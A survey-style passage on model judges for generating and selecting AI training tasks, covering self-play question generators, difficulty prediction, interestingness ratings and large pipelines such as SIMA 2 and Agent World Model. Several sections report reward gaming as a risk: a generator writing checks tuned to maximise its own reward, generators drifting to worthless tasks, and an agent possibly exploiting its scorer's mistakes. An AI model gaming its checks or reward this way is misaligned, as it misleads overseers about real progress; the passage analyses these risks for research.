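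Wrong answers may not be the only cause of the decline. Huang and colleagues found that their smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its training answers were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until that share had fallen to 49%. They suggest that training a model only on material it generated also reduces variety and amplifies the model's existing biases.

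To test the effect of invalid questions, Li and colleagues trained solvers on two sets of 1,273 questions each. The sets shared 766 valid questions, and the other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. The solver trained on the repaired questions had a final score of 49.9, compared with 46.5 for the other. GPT-5.6-Sol made the repairs and may have improved the questions in other ways, but this is still a fairly direct measurement of how much invalid questions hurt training.

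In round five, the difficulty filter lowered the share of valid questions from 39.5% to 27.6%, which means a valid question was only about three-fifths as likely to pass as an invalid one. Huang and colleagues had described the filter as an implicit quality control, and scores did fall when they removed it. Both findings can be true because the filter removes questions that are too easy to teach the solver anything, but among the rest it favours those that confuse the solver because they are invalid.

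### Measured success and a judge's opinion

Success rates are most useful for identifying trivial tasks. If an agent succeeds every time, we don't need a judge to assess the task's difficulty. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments by hand, each with its own program for checking answers. They made the problems in an environment one level harder whenever the model reached 90% accuracy at the current level. They didn't need a judge because people had already made sure that the problems and checks were sound. In other settings, a judge can still save computation by rejecting a task before the agent tries it.

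A success rate of zero suggests that a task may be unsolvable, but a judge might find the contradiction or missing condition that makes it so. Li and colleagues trained their solver to reply "invalid" to questions with such flaws, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. By round ten it caught 86% of the invalid questions in a held-out set, while R-Zero's solvers never caught more than 26%. Its balanced accuracy of 73% implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid questions. This is less serious than it would be in an examiner, because the generator can always write more questions.

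Success rates also don't detect redundancy, as in the silverware example. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, point out that a generator could earn its full reward forever by asking for longer and longer multiplications. R-Zero's penalty for similar wording was meant to prevent such narrowing, but the five most common types of question still grew from 17% to 69% of the training set in five rounds. The penalty treated questions of the most common type as 22 separate groups. Li and colleagues instead had a language model compare each question with eight others and withheld the reward if any was essentially the same exercise. The top five types then made up 24% of the training set in round five. Comparing each question with sixteen others increased variety further but lowered test scores, possibly because the stricter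 rule also excluded harder versions of familiar exercises.

More sophisticated measurements don't necessarily solve the problem. In a theorem-proving experiment, *CompassPlay* rewarded the generator when a new theorem affected the solver in the same way as an existing theorem that the generator could see. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies of the ones they started from. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a different failure, in which the generator drifts towards artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver. To counter this, it uses a language model to score each problem on how natural it is and how relevant it is to the theorems the solver hasn't yet proved. A computer checks the proofs in both systems, so sound checking alone doesn't prevent a generator from producing worthless tasks.

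Degenerate rewards are where success rates can do the most harm. Suppose the agent accomplishes a task with probability s, the check wrongly fails a share a of good attempts, and it wrongly passes a share b of bad ones. The measured success rate is then

p = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

An agent can score 0.5 on a task it always accomplishes if the check fails half its attempts, or on a task it never accomplishes if the check passes half of them. Like the coin toss, both tasks look ideal to a system that aims for a score of 0.5, and this may not change however much the agent practises.

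A generator that writes its own checks could even learn to exploit this. In Wei and colleagues' system, one model plants bugs in real software, writes the script that tests for them, and then tries to repair them. Before using a script, the system runs it to confirm, among other things, that tests pass on the original code and that some fail once the bug is in place. Wei and colleagues argue that a capable enough generator could still meet such requirements with a check that depends little on the solver's skill and is tuned to produce whichever success rate earns the generator the most reward. The argument is theoretical, and their solver did improve by 10.4 points on a standard test of software repair. They recommend basing tasks on real code and limiting how far the generator is trained. A judge that reads the check might notice such a fault if it is instructed to look for one.

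Li and colleagues' ablations provide the best evidence for combining the two approaches. They keep R-Zero's success-based reward and add the judgements of validity and repetition. The figures are each version's best average mathematics score in the first five rounds.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Both judgements | 51.6 |
| Validity only | 51.0 |
| Repetition only | 50.3 |
| Neither (R-Zero) | 49.1 |

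These gaps are small, but they widened over ten rounds. The version with both judgements kept its gains and scored 51.9 in the last round. Performance collapsed late in the run without the validity judgement, while removing the repetition judgement caused a decline that still left the model above its untrained level. The validity judge also had to keep training alongside the generator. When Li and colleagues froze it after its initial training, the mathematics score was 49.9, slightly lower than with no validity judge, although coding and general reasoning scores were somewhat higher.

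## Tests of models' predictions of difficulty

Measuring an agent's success rate requires letting it attempt the task, and long tasks can take hours per attempt. A model that could predict the result would save most of that time. OMNI-EPIC already relies on such predictions, and in the single run without the prompt's wording about learnable tasks, its robot learned nothing.

Studies of these predictions address three questions that are easy to confuse: how hard a task is for agents in general, how likely a particular agent is to succeed at it now, and whether practice would help that agent. A judge choosing training tasks also needs to answer the third. Suppose a robot crosses a new bridge in 5% of its attempts. Most other robots might cross it easily, and the 5% might be either the beginning of a skill or luck that practice won't improve.

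### From outcomes to a difficulty score

Average success rates are a poor guide to general difficulty when different agents have attempted different tasks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, corrects for this by estimating the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. In the simplest version, the probability that agent a succeeds at task t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θₐ − βₜ)))

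where θₐ is the agent's ability and βₜ the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the agent succeeds half the time.

Suppose tasks A and B both have a 50% success rate, but agents of ability 2 attempted A and agents of ability −1 attempted B. The formula gives A a difficulty of 2 and B a difficulty of −1. An agent of ability 0.5 has an 18% chance of success on A and an 82% chance on B. Nobody knows the abilities beforehand, so a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the recorded outcomes.

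This model ranks the tasks in the same order for every agent, because higher ability raises the chance of success on all of them. It can't represent the house-searching agents described earlier, which failed under different conditions. It also doesn't separate impossible tasks from very hard ones, since both get high difficulty scores.

### Predicting general difficulty

Krsteski and Meyer collected 415,470 outcomes from 17 benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, web navigation, cybersecurity and other work. Their main analysis includes 5,230 tasks and 497 agents, each a language model combined with the software through which it acts. They estimated every task's difficulty with the formula above, then rescaled the scores within each benchmark. This removed differences in difficulty between benchmarks, so predictors were tested only on differences between tasks in the same benchmark.

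They did not ask a model for its opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote out some reasoning about each task, based on descriptions of the task, the environment and the available actions. Smaller language models then processed this text, and the researchers recorded the entropy at each position:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability the model gives to v as the next token. Entropy is high when many continuations seem about equally likely. Other inputs included an embedding of the reasoning, the structure of the task text, facts about the benchmark and the disagreement among five models. A regression learned from tasks of known difficulty how to turn these inputs into a prediction. None of the inputs describes a particular agent, so the study tests only predictions of general difficulty.

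The table gives rank correlations between predicted and estimated difficulty, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Inputs | New tasks from familiar benchmarks | Tasks from an unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All inputs | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The full set of inputs clearly beat text length on familiar benchmarks. On unseen ones, entropy alone was only slightly better than length, and the embedding was worse. In a separate comparison of regression methods, Krsteski and Meyer measured how often a predictor identified the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark. Ridge regression was right 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

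Predicting difficulty this way takes about a twenty-fifth of the tokens needed to run each task ten times, so it might be worth using to decide which candidates to try first. But it would be a poor filter, especially for a generator that keeps inventing new kinds of environment, because those are more like an unseen benchmark.

Krsteski and Meyer also suggest using prediction errors to find faulty tasks. If agents do much worse than predicted, the task may be impossible, and if they do much better, they may have seen it before. They illustrate this with two software tasks that an OpenAI audit had already examined. One lacked information in its prompt, and agents solved it only 9% of the time. The other showed signs of contamination, and agents solved it 72% of the time. As expected, agents did worse than predicted on the first task and better on the second. However, the predictor had given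 both tasks the same score, 0.05, so the difference between the two errors came entirely from the measured results. Two examples aren't enough to establish that the prediction adds anything, and the method still requires agents to attempt the tasks.

### Predicting whether a particular agent will succeed

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a language model's judgement by having one rate coding tasks on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge a task requires. A regression converted the ratings into a difficulty score, and the item response formula combined this score with an agent's ability, estimated from its results on other tasks.

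They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Krsteski and Meyer object that a high AUC may only reflect differences between agents. In their own data, giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Difficulties estimated from the outcomes gave 0.937, so predictions of difficulty need an AUC well above 0.715 to be useful.

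This objection does not apply to the results in *Agent Psychometrics*, because the baseline there also ignores differences between tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, the AUC was 0.718 for the baseline, 0.840 for the model's ratings and 0.945 for the difficulties estimated from outcomes. The ratings closed about half the gap between the baseline and the estimated difficulties. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks, they closed about a third, with an AUC of 0.794 compared with 0.732 for the baseline and 0.932 for the estimated difficulties. They also closed a little over a third of the gap on two benchmarks left out of training.

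The rating model had access to the code repository, the tests and a reference solution. When it read only the problem statement, the AUC fell from 0.845 to 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified but barely changed on Terminal-Bench 2.0. So a judge that reads a task's code may predict difficulty better than one that reads only the description, at least for some kinds of task. But the regression that turned the ratings into predictions was fitted to the results of many agents, and a language model asked directly about difficulty does not have that data.

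In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models directly how likely an agent built on the same model was to succeed at each of 100 software tasks. The model gave its estimate before any attempt, after exploring the code without running anything. Each AUC below is for a single agent, so differences in ability between agents can't inflate it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

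| Model | AUC before any attempt | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 22% |

With only 100 tasks, the confidence intervals for GPT and Claude extend down to about 0.5, so their modest advantage over chance is uncertain. All three models also greatly overestimated the agent's chance of success. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, although the agent failed at 78% of the tasks. A selector that used Gemini's estimates to keep tasks of middling difficulty would have rejected nearly all of them as too easy. Rescaling the estimates against measured results would correct the overestimation but wouldn't improve the ranking of the tasks by difficulty.

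A vote among the three models would not have helped much either. For 87% of the tasks, they agreed on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The models were also slightly worse at distinguishing successes from failures after reading the finished code of a proposed solution, although the differences were within the margin of error.

More capable models may not be better at predicting difficulty. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that most models predicted their own success better than chance, but all were overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail, except within the Claude family. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) found that models were generally poor at predicting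 features of their own answers, including whether a question would be difficult for them, and that larger models were not consistently better.

### Strong judges and weaker learners

In many pipelines the judge is much more capable than the agent in training. Exam questions can test how well such a judge predicts difficulty, because examiners have records of how often students get them wrong. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave over 20 models the questions and correct answers from medical, English and university-entrance tests, and asked them to rate the difficulty of more than 4,000 questions.

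The models' predictions of difficulty had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the students' results. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. Agreement was weakest on the medical questions, at 0.13, and strongest in mathematics, at 0.41. The more advanced models tended to underestimate difficulty and to agree with one another more than with the students.

A likely reason is that the models could easily answer many questions that students found hard. Over 90% of the models correctly answered 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students. Telling a model to act like a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging GPT-5's ratings across several imagined students raised its correlation to 0.47, but Li and colleagues attribute this to noise averaging out. A judge prompted to imagine a beginner may have similar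 trouble, although a robot or a small language model can fail for quite different reasons than a student.

Another way to estimate difficulty is to have models attempt the questions instead of rating them. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.866 between language models' and students' pass rates on programming exams, but its p-values imply a sample of only about eight problems. In the much larger set of examination questions, difficulty estimated from the models' own answers correlated with difficulty for students at only 0.13 to 0.39. On some of the harder programming problems, the models' pass rates were also far higher than the students'. Another model's attempts may therefore put tasks in a useful order without showing which are too hard for the learner.

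### Predicting whether practice would help

In a small trial described in an appendix to the OMNI paper, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge whether tasks were learnable as well as interesting. They gave it a few examples of tasks that were both, and it selected further tasks and explained its choices. The paper calls the result "preliminary evidence" that a model can combine the two judgements. It reports no accuracy figure and no comparison with measured learning progress, so the trial shows only that GPT-4 can give a reasonable-looking answer.

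Even an accurate prediction of success would not show whether practice helps. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Solvability*, using mathematics and logic problems and a small language model. They divided the problems into three groups by the model's initial success rate. They then split each group into problems on which the model improved more during a short trial run and problems on which it improved less, keeping the average initial success rates of the two halves nearly equal. Finally, they trained the model on each half.

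In the hardest mathematics group, the model initially solved about 0.15% of the problems in either half, so the initial success rate could not show which half was better for training. Training on the half where the model had improved more in the trial run led to a peak accuracy of 43.4% on separate tests, against 33.8% for the other half. The half with more improvement did better in all six comparisons, though some gaps were small.

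To use this in practice, Zhou and colleagues train on about 3% of the problems, compare the model's success rate on every problem before and after, and compute

score = (1 − r_before) × max(0, r_after − r_before)

Problems with higher scores then appear more often in the main training run. Averaged over two runs per method, this raised peak mathematics accuracy from 39.7% with random selection to 41.1%. Using only the initial success rate reached 40.8%, and in logic it matched the full score. The main benefit of measuring improvement was faster training in mathematics. Because the method requires attempts at every problem, it shows what a judge should predict but doesn't test whether a judge can predict it.

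MAGELLAN, the system tested in the text game Little-Zoo, uses an agent's attempts at some goals to estimate its chance of succeeding at others. It treats the change in that estimate as learning progress. If the estimate for a goal rises from 0.15 to 0.40, the learning progress is 0.25, even if the agent has never tried that goal.

Gaven and colleagues tested these predictions on goals left out of training. The average error, measured as the gap between predicted and actual success rates, was 0.01 for picking up objects and 0.08 for growing herbivores, but 0.30 for growing carnivores, which the agent had not fully mastered. Averaged over the four kinds of achievable goal, the error was 0.11. A tracker with a separate record for each goal had to use a success rate of zero for new goals, and its error was 0.53. With groups defined by experts, the error was 0.09. The trained predictor also grouped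 impossible goals by the reason they were impossible, although it mistook a few carnivore goals for impossible ones.

These are good predictions of one agent's current chances of success in a simple world with many similar goals. They are less useful for predicting the effect of practice, because the progress estimate describes the recent past. When Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals while the agent was learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN transferred its estimates to similar new goals and training continued smoothly. MAGELLAN had no useful signal to transfer when they replaced the goals while the agent was making no progress on anything.

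Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, addressed that gap by asking a model when practice would start to work. Their agent had 256 goals in Craftax, a game of exploration and crafting. Before training, Gemini 3.7 Flash considered each goal and either judged that a beginner could practise it productively or named up to three other goals the agent should be able to reach first. The researchers repeated the process five times and combined the answers into a readiness score:

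f(m) = E₀(m) + Σₛ E(s, m) p(s)

E₀(m) is the share of answers that describe goal m as suitable for a beginner, E(s, m) is the weight on goal s as a sign of readiness for m, and p(s) is the agent's current success rate on s. Suppose every answer gives only "collect 32 pieces of wood" as the sign of readiness for collecting 64. If the agent collects 32 in 60% of attempts but has never collected 64, its readiness score for collecting 64 is 0.6, while its learning progress on that goal is zero.

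With five runs per method, adding the readiness scores to learning progress helped the agent improve earlier on two of four target goals, reaching the dungeon and defeating a skeleton. But the agent still never collected 64 pieces of wood or placed a furnace. When the system also used Gemini's predictions of which goals would help with others, the final success rates were 17% for the wood and 79% for the furnace. The study did not measure how often Gemini was right about when practice would begin to help.

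A faulty generated task could also get a high readiness score. If the code for "collect 64 pieces of wood" never registered success, the score would still rise as the agent got better at collecting 32. The system uses readiness scores for goals whose success rate is at most 5%, so it would keep giving the agent a task that could never be completed.

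## Comparisons of models' and people's sense of interest

OMNI nearly matched a hand-written oracle in Crafter, but this result hardly tested its assumption that foundation models share people's sense of what is interesting. Later work often treats the assumption as settled. For example, *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites OMNI when stating that foundation models have human notions of interestingness.

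The assumption covers two abilities. The first is noticing that an item is dull, like a 31-metre bridge after a 30-metre one. The second is recognising a stepping stone, an early discovery that leads to more valuable ones in ways nobody foresaw. Models could have the first without the second.

### Ratings of mathematics problems

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 crowdworkers with college mathematics experience to rate problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. The set had 18 problems: eight from American school contests, a rewritten version of each, and two controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?". Each person rated ten. Twelve language models from five families rated the same problems, 20 times each.

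The researchers compared average ratings using R², the squared correlation, which is 1 when two sets of averages are perfectly linearly related. The models' R² with people ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. Random halves of the people had an R² of 0.72 with each other, so the best models predicted the average rating about as well as other people did. However, the sample was only 18 problems, and one of them, 28 + 13, makes agreement easier because most raters will rate it near the bottom.

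Most models did not reproduce the range of people's opinions. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, a model's ratings would have to move to match the spread of people's ratings of the same problem. By this measure, two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart, while Mistral 7B, a small model, was 12.4 points from people and OpenAI's o3 was 21.9. The models' reasons also varied less than people's. When 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated how much qualities such as an elegant statement mattered to them, their answers covered the whole four-point scale. Most models used only one or two points of the scale for each quality, even when asked 50 times.

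Models' interest ratings also followed their difficulty ratings more closely than people's did. The R² between the two ratings averaged 0.47 for individual people, but was about 0.9 or higher for most of the reasoning models. Some of this gap may arise because averaging a model's 20 answers removes noise. Still, a judge whose interest ratings mostly follow difficulty adds little to a pipeline that already measures difficulty.

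Agreement was much weaker on problems written by models, which are closest to what a pipeline's judge rates. Three models wrote 90 problems, the researchers removed the invalid ones by hand, and 30 new participants rated two batches. The best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.336 with the participants' (R² = 0.11, p = 0.109), which could be chance. Models that agreed more with people on human-written problems did not agree more with them on these. The p-value implies that the correlation was calculated on only about 24 problems, and their average ratings ran from 44 to 83, which left less variation to predict. People's ratings can also be puzzling, as when a routine exercise in simultaneous equations came second in its batch.

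### Fairness and fun in unfamiliar games

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and language models' judgments of 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, most of them new. In one, players need four in a row on a 7 × 7 board, but the first player can win only along a diagonal. Without playing them, more than 450 people judged how fair or how much fun the games would be. About 20 people answered each question about each game, and each model answered it 20 times.

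To measure fairness, Collins and colleagues asked for each game's likely result, which they converted to a scale from −1 (the first player is sure to lose) to 1 (sure to win). For the 78 games where they could estimate the result of perfect play, people's average answers had an R² of 0.62 with those estimates. OpenAI's models improved from 0.38 for GPT-4 to 0.50 for o1, 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5. Their agreement with people also rose up to o3, but fell with GPT-5. In one game, players need three in a row on a 5 × 5 board, and the first player can win only with a diagonal row. People expected a nearly even contest, with an average of 0.12, while GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting always answered 1. GPT-5 may well have been right, but its answer is a poor guide to how the game looks to a beginner. Capable models similarly underestimated how hard students would find exam questions.

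Whether a game is fun has no correct answer, and participants could define fun as they liked. Models that answered without first reasoning in words matched people poorly. Reasoning models did better, but more advanced ones weren't consistently closer to people, a pattern that Collins and colleagues call "jagged". In the six models whose reasoning they could read, at least 95% of responses mentioned how challenging the game was, and nearly all mentioned its strategic depth. Depending on the model, 48% to 86% mentioned balance and 48% to 74% mentioned novelty. Two judges with the same prompt may therefore apply different standards. This problem could affect OMNI-EPIC's second judge, which can accept a task for being fun to watch but is given no definition of fun.

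### Theorems that mathematicians single out

Instead of running a survey, Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied choices that mathematicians had already made. In this approach, the more interesting a theorem is to a group, the more likely the group is to single it out:

Pr[y_c(x) = 1] = F_c(I_c(x))

Here y_c(x) is 1 if group c singled out theorem x, I_c(x) is the theorem's interest to that group, and F_c is any increasing function. The choices give only a ranking by interest, and the ranking is imperfect because a theorem can also become prominent for having a famous author or being easy to teach.

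The main data are 237,115 theorems in Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics. Contributors had marked 3,205 as the main results of their files, 414 were on curated lists such as "100 theorems", and 1,684 had names. The language model Qwen2.5-32B, which was not shown the names, rated from 0 to 9 how significant mathematicians would find each theorem. Gangloff compared these ratings with a regression on measurable features, including the length of the proof relative to the statement and the range of subfields it draws on. The table gives AUCs for ranking the theorems that people singled out higher than the rest.

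| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Language model, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Regression on all features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Regression and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The language model's success is good evidence that it has learned something about what mathematicians value, since nobody trained it on these choices. When it was also given the proofs, the model matched the regression on main results and named theorems and outperformed it on curated lists. Gangloff attributes the model's advantage on curated lists to knowledge of the canon, the results that courses and surveys present as landmarks. Memory of particular papers doesn't explain the model's success, because it was no worse at identifying the theorems stated in a paper's introduction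 when the paper appeared after the model's release.

The preferences were also widely shared. A single set of feature weights kept 91% to 99% of the predictive signal for each of the three kinds of choice, and separate weights for each branch of mathematics did not help. This gives some support to the idea that people, or at least mathematicians, share a sense of what is interesting.

An AUC of 0.759 is more useful for discarding weak candidates than for finding rare good ones. If the model's scores for main results and for other theorems follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that removes half of the other theorems would lose only about 16% of the main results. A stricter cutoff that removes 90% of the other theorems would lose about 61% of the main results. Main results are so rare that they would still make up only 5% of the theorems left.

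Close variants were harder to judge. Gangloff had a language model write weaker, more specialised and more general versions of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. The judge ranked the original first in 45% of groups, against 26% by chance. The regression reached 62%, but mainly by using the preceding text in each theorem's file, which contributors had written to lead up to it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a similar weakness in judges of open-ended writing. GPT-4o's overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.434 with people's preferences across all responses, but roughly zero on those that people had scored most alike. Such cases leave little difference to predict, so some decline is inevitable. Even so, these results suggest that models may not reject subtler repetition as easily as GPT-3 rejected "collect two pieces of wood".

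### Picbreeder with models as the choosers

A rating of one item doesn't show where a long series of choices will lead. Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008, recorded such series. The paper *Picbreeder* explains that users selected images they liked, the software bred a new generation from them, and other users could continue from the results. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reports over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 images in seven years. Each image comes from a small neural network that turns a pixel's position into brightness and colour, so mutating the network can alter the whole picture.

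*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* describes a copy of the site in which vision-language models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, make the choices. At the start of a session, the model sees up to 100 published images and either picks one to continue from or starts from scratch. It chooses parents from 15 images in each of 20 generations, then publishes one image with a title. New instances of the model rate the published images from 1 to 5, and the ratings influence which images appear in later sessions. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions and was repeated six times.

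The prompt tells the model to evolve images "that resemble familiar real-world objects", whereas users of the original Picbreeder site could pursue whatever they liked. The experiment therefore tests how models pursue a broad goal more than what they would choose freely.

The study uses four measures. Object recall compares 1,824 common objects with the images that match them best. Visual variety measures how much the images differ according to an image model, and caption variety does the same for one-sentence descriptions of them. Tree balance is low when most images descend from a few favourites.

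| Who chose | Object recall | Visual variety | Caption variety | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Model, standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

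With standard settings, the model came close to people on object recall, so it could steer towards recognisable things. But its images were hardly more varied than randomly chosen ones. The researchers found the human archive more evocative, with sharper images and larger leaps from one to the next. They say the model lacked "boldness and discernment", which they suggest might come from choosing on a whim, remembering the past, and involving many different people.

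Some randomness increased variety without reducing object recall. A model that saw only the current images published many duplicates. Seeing one previous step reduced the duplicates, but with ten previous steps, several runs filled with near-identical images of soda cans seen from above.

For the third idea, the researchers gave each session one of 1,000 short personality descriptions, such as "You act like a child collecting shiny pebbles on a beach." Caption variety rose slightly above the human level, but 10% to 20% of the images were now noisy, unrecognizable patterns. The researchers suspect that these work like adversarial images, which models interpret in ways people would not, so the caption score probably overstates the real variety.

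They also think their fixed-length sessions may have limited the models. They set the length at 20 generations because models that could decide when to stop soon published one minor variation after another. Half of the human sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer, but the longest lasted 765. They propose letting models continue indefinitely, training them on the choices Picbreeder's users made, and asking people to judge the results.

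### Signs of narrowing

The standard Picbreeder runs often contained dozens of minor variations on one form, such as a fox or a fishbone. Tree balance was only 0.275 even when the model just rated images and chose where each session began, with every choice within a session made at random. The model kept returning to the same ancestors, which the researchers call "stubborn favoritism".

Models from one family can have different favourites. Gemini 3 Pro, which did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, often fixated on mushroom shapes, while a smaller Gemini model filled its archive with psychedelic patterns. In the mathematics study, however, models from the same family often gave very similar ratings. The average correlation was 0.95 between OpenAI's models and 0.90 within both the Qwen and Mistral families, though only 0.65 between the two Llama models. A panel of judges from one family may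 therefore add little variety. Pooling o3 with GPT-5 left the ratings 20.6 points from people's, but pooling o3 with three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.1, about the same as between two groups of people.

Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, measured how populations narrowed during a run. A vision-language model compared pairs of simulated soft robots by how well their movement fit one of five words, such as "adorably" or "weirdly", and the winners became parents. After 50 generations, the average genetic difference within a population was 33.9 under random selection and below 20 for all five words. Any consistent preference, whether a model's or a person's, would narrow a population, so this doesn't show that models narrow it more than people do. In a small trial, people's individual choices only partly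 agreed with the model's, yet the robots they bred were broadly similar to the model's in shape and movement. Some different words also led to similar robots, so rewording a judge's prompt may change its choices less than expected.

It remains unclear whether models are unusually uniform. *Artificial Hivemind* argues that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that the earlier paper compares these answers with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ more, and has no human baseline. It also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse, and it leaves open whether the uniformity is real. The Picbreeder study has only one human baseline, which comes from a site with different instructions and a much larger variety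 of users.

### Dull variants and stepping stones

Agreement with average human ratings may be enough for a judge to reject obvious repeats, but those averages are also a poor guide to stepping stones. On the original Picbreeder, one line of images went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The people who chose the eye and the frog had no reason to expect a car. The models' comparable line went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and a car, so most of its steps were already close to the result. Two examples picked by the researchers can't establish a general difference, but the human one shows that a useful intermediate step can survive because somebody liked it for another reason.

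For this to work, people's tastes only had to differ enough that some kept images others would have passed over; nobody had to foresee the car. A single judge that perfectly predicted the average rating would remove those differences. The 1,000 personalities were an attempt to restore them, and the more balanced family tree suggests that the attempt partly succeeded, despite the noisy images.

Gangloff's results for mathematical definitions come closest to a direct test of whether models recognise stepping stones, because a definition is valuable mainly for the theorems it makes possible. Mathlib's contributors had marked 2,735 of 43,306 definitions as main ones. The language model's AUC for identifying them was 0.549, barely better than chance. Features available when a definition was written gave 0.609, and measures of how much later work used it gave 0.677. Gangloff suggests that a system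 exploring mathematics could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. OMNI-EPIC does something similar with tasks that pass its filter, but it doesn't test whether a task its second judge rejected would have been a useful stepping stone.

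## Reports from large training pipelines

Developers who generate thousands of tasks have published accounts of how they use model judges. These judges mostly decide whether an environment runs, how hard a task is, or whether an agent completed it. None of the four pipelines below has a separate judge that decides whether a finished task is interesting, the question OMNI started from.

### SIMA 2

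SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent, fine-tuned from Gemini, that plays 3D games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a training loop with two more Gemini models. One, the task setter, gives the agent an instruction that seems achievable from the current state of the game. The other watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with points for completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

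The SIMA Team does not describe any step that checks a task before the agent tries it. In an earlier, stricter stage of SIMA 2's training, people suggested most of the tasks, code verified success, and the team dropped tasks that a person could not finish within the time limit.

To validate the scorer, the team adjusted the scorer's prompt until its scores matched people's preferences between pairs of videos. The paper calls this set small and doesn't report how often the scorer agreed with people, on these videos or new ones. In the main evaluations, when code could not determine success, the team had five people rate each video because raters sometimes disagree.

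The first test of the loop used ASKA, a Viking survival game that was new to the agent, and a fixed set of tasks written by people. The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. But the Gemini scorer supplied both the training reward and these results, so the agent could have improved its scores by learning to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

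A second test in ASKA was more independent. The task setter chose the practice tasks, focusing on weak skills such as using the crafting menu. The researchers then instructed the trained agent by hand to see how far it could progress in the game. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2. The team did not train another agent on randomly chosen tasks, so the result doesn't show how much the task setter's choices helped.

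The agent also practised in worlds made by Genie 3, a model that generates a scene frame by frame in response to the player's actions. It trained in cities and was then tested in natural landscapes. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. The account of this experiment doesn't mention the task setter, so the experiment probably tested the scoring and training more than the choice of tasks. Genie 3 worlds have no program that a judge could read. One training task was to find a lollipop in a candy store, and a judge could tell only from the video whether the generated store had one.

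### Agent World Model

Agent World Model (AWM) generates software applications for language-model agents to operate. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used it to build 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks:

1. Starting from 100 popular websites, a language model invents further applications. A second model call rejects those that mainly display content, and an embedding filter removes near-copies. Caps on each category stop common types, such as online shops, from taking over.
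2. GPT-5 writes ten tasks for each application.
3. GPT-5 designs a database that makes the tasks possible and fills it with sample records.
4. GPT-5 writes the tools that the agent will use to read and change the database. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
5. For each task, GPT-5 writes verification code that compares the database before and after an attempt.

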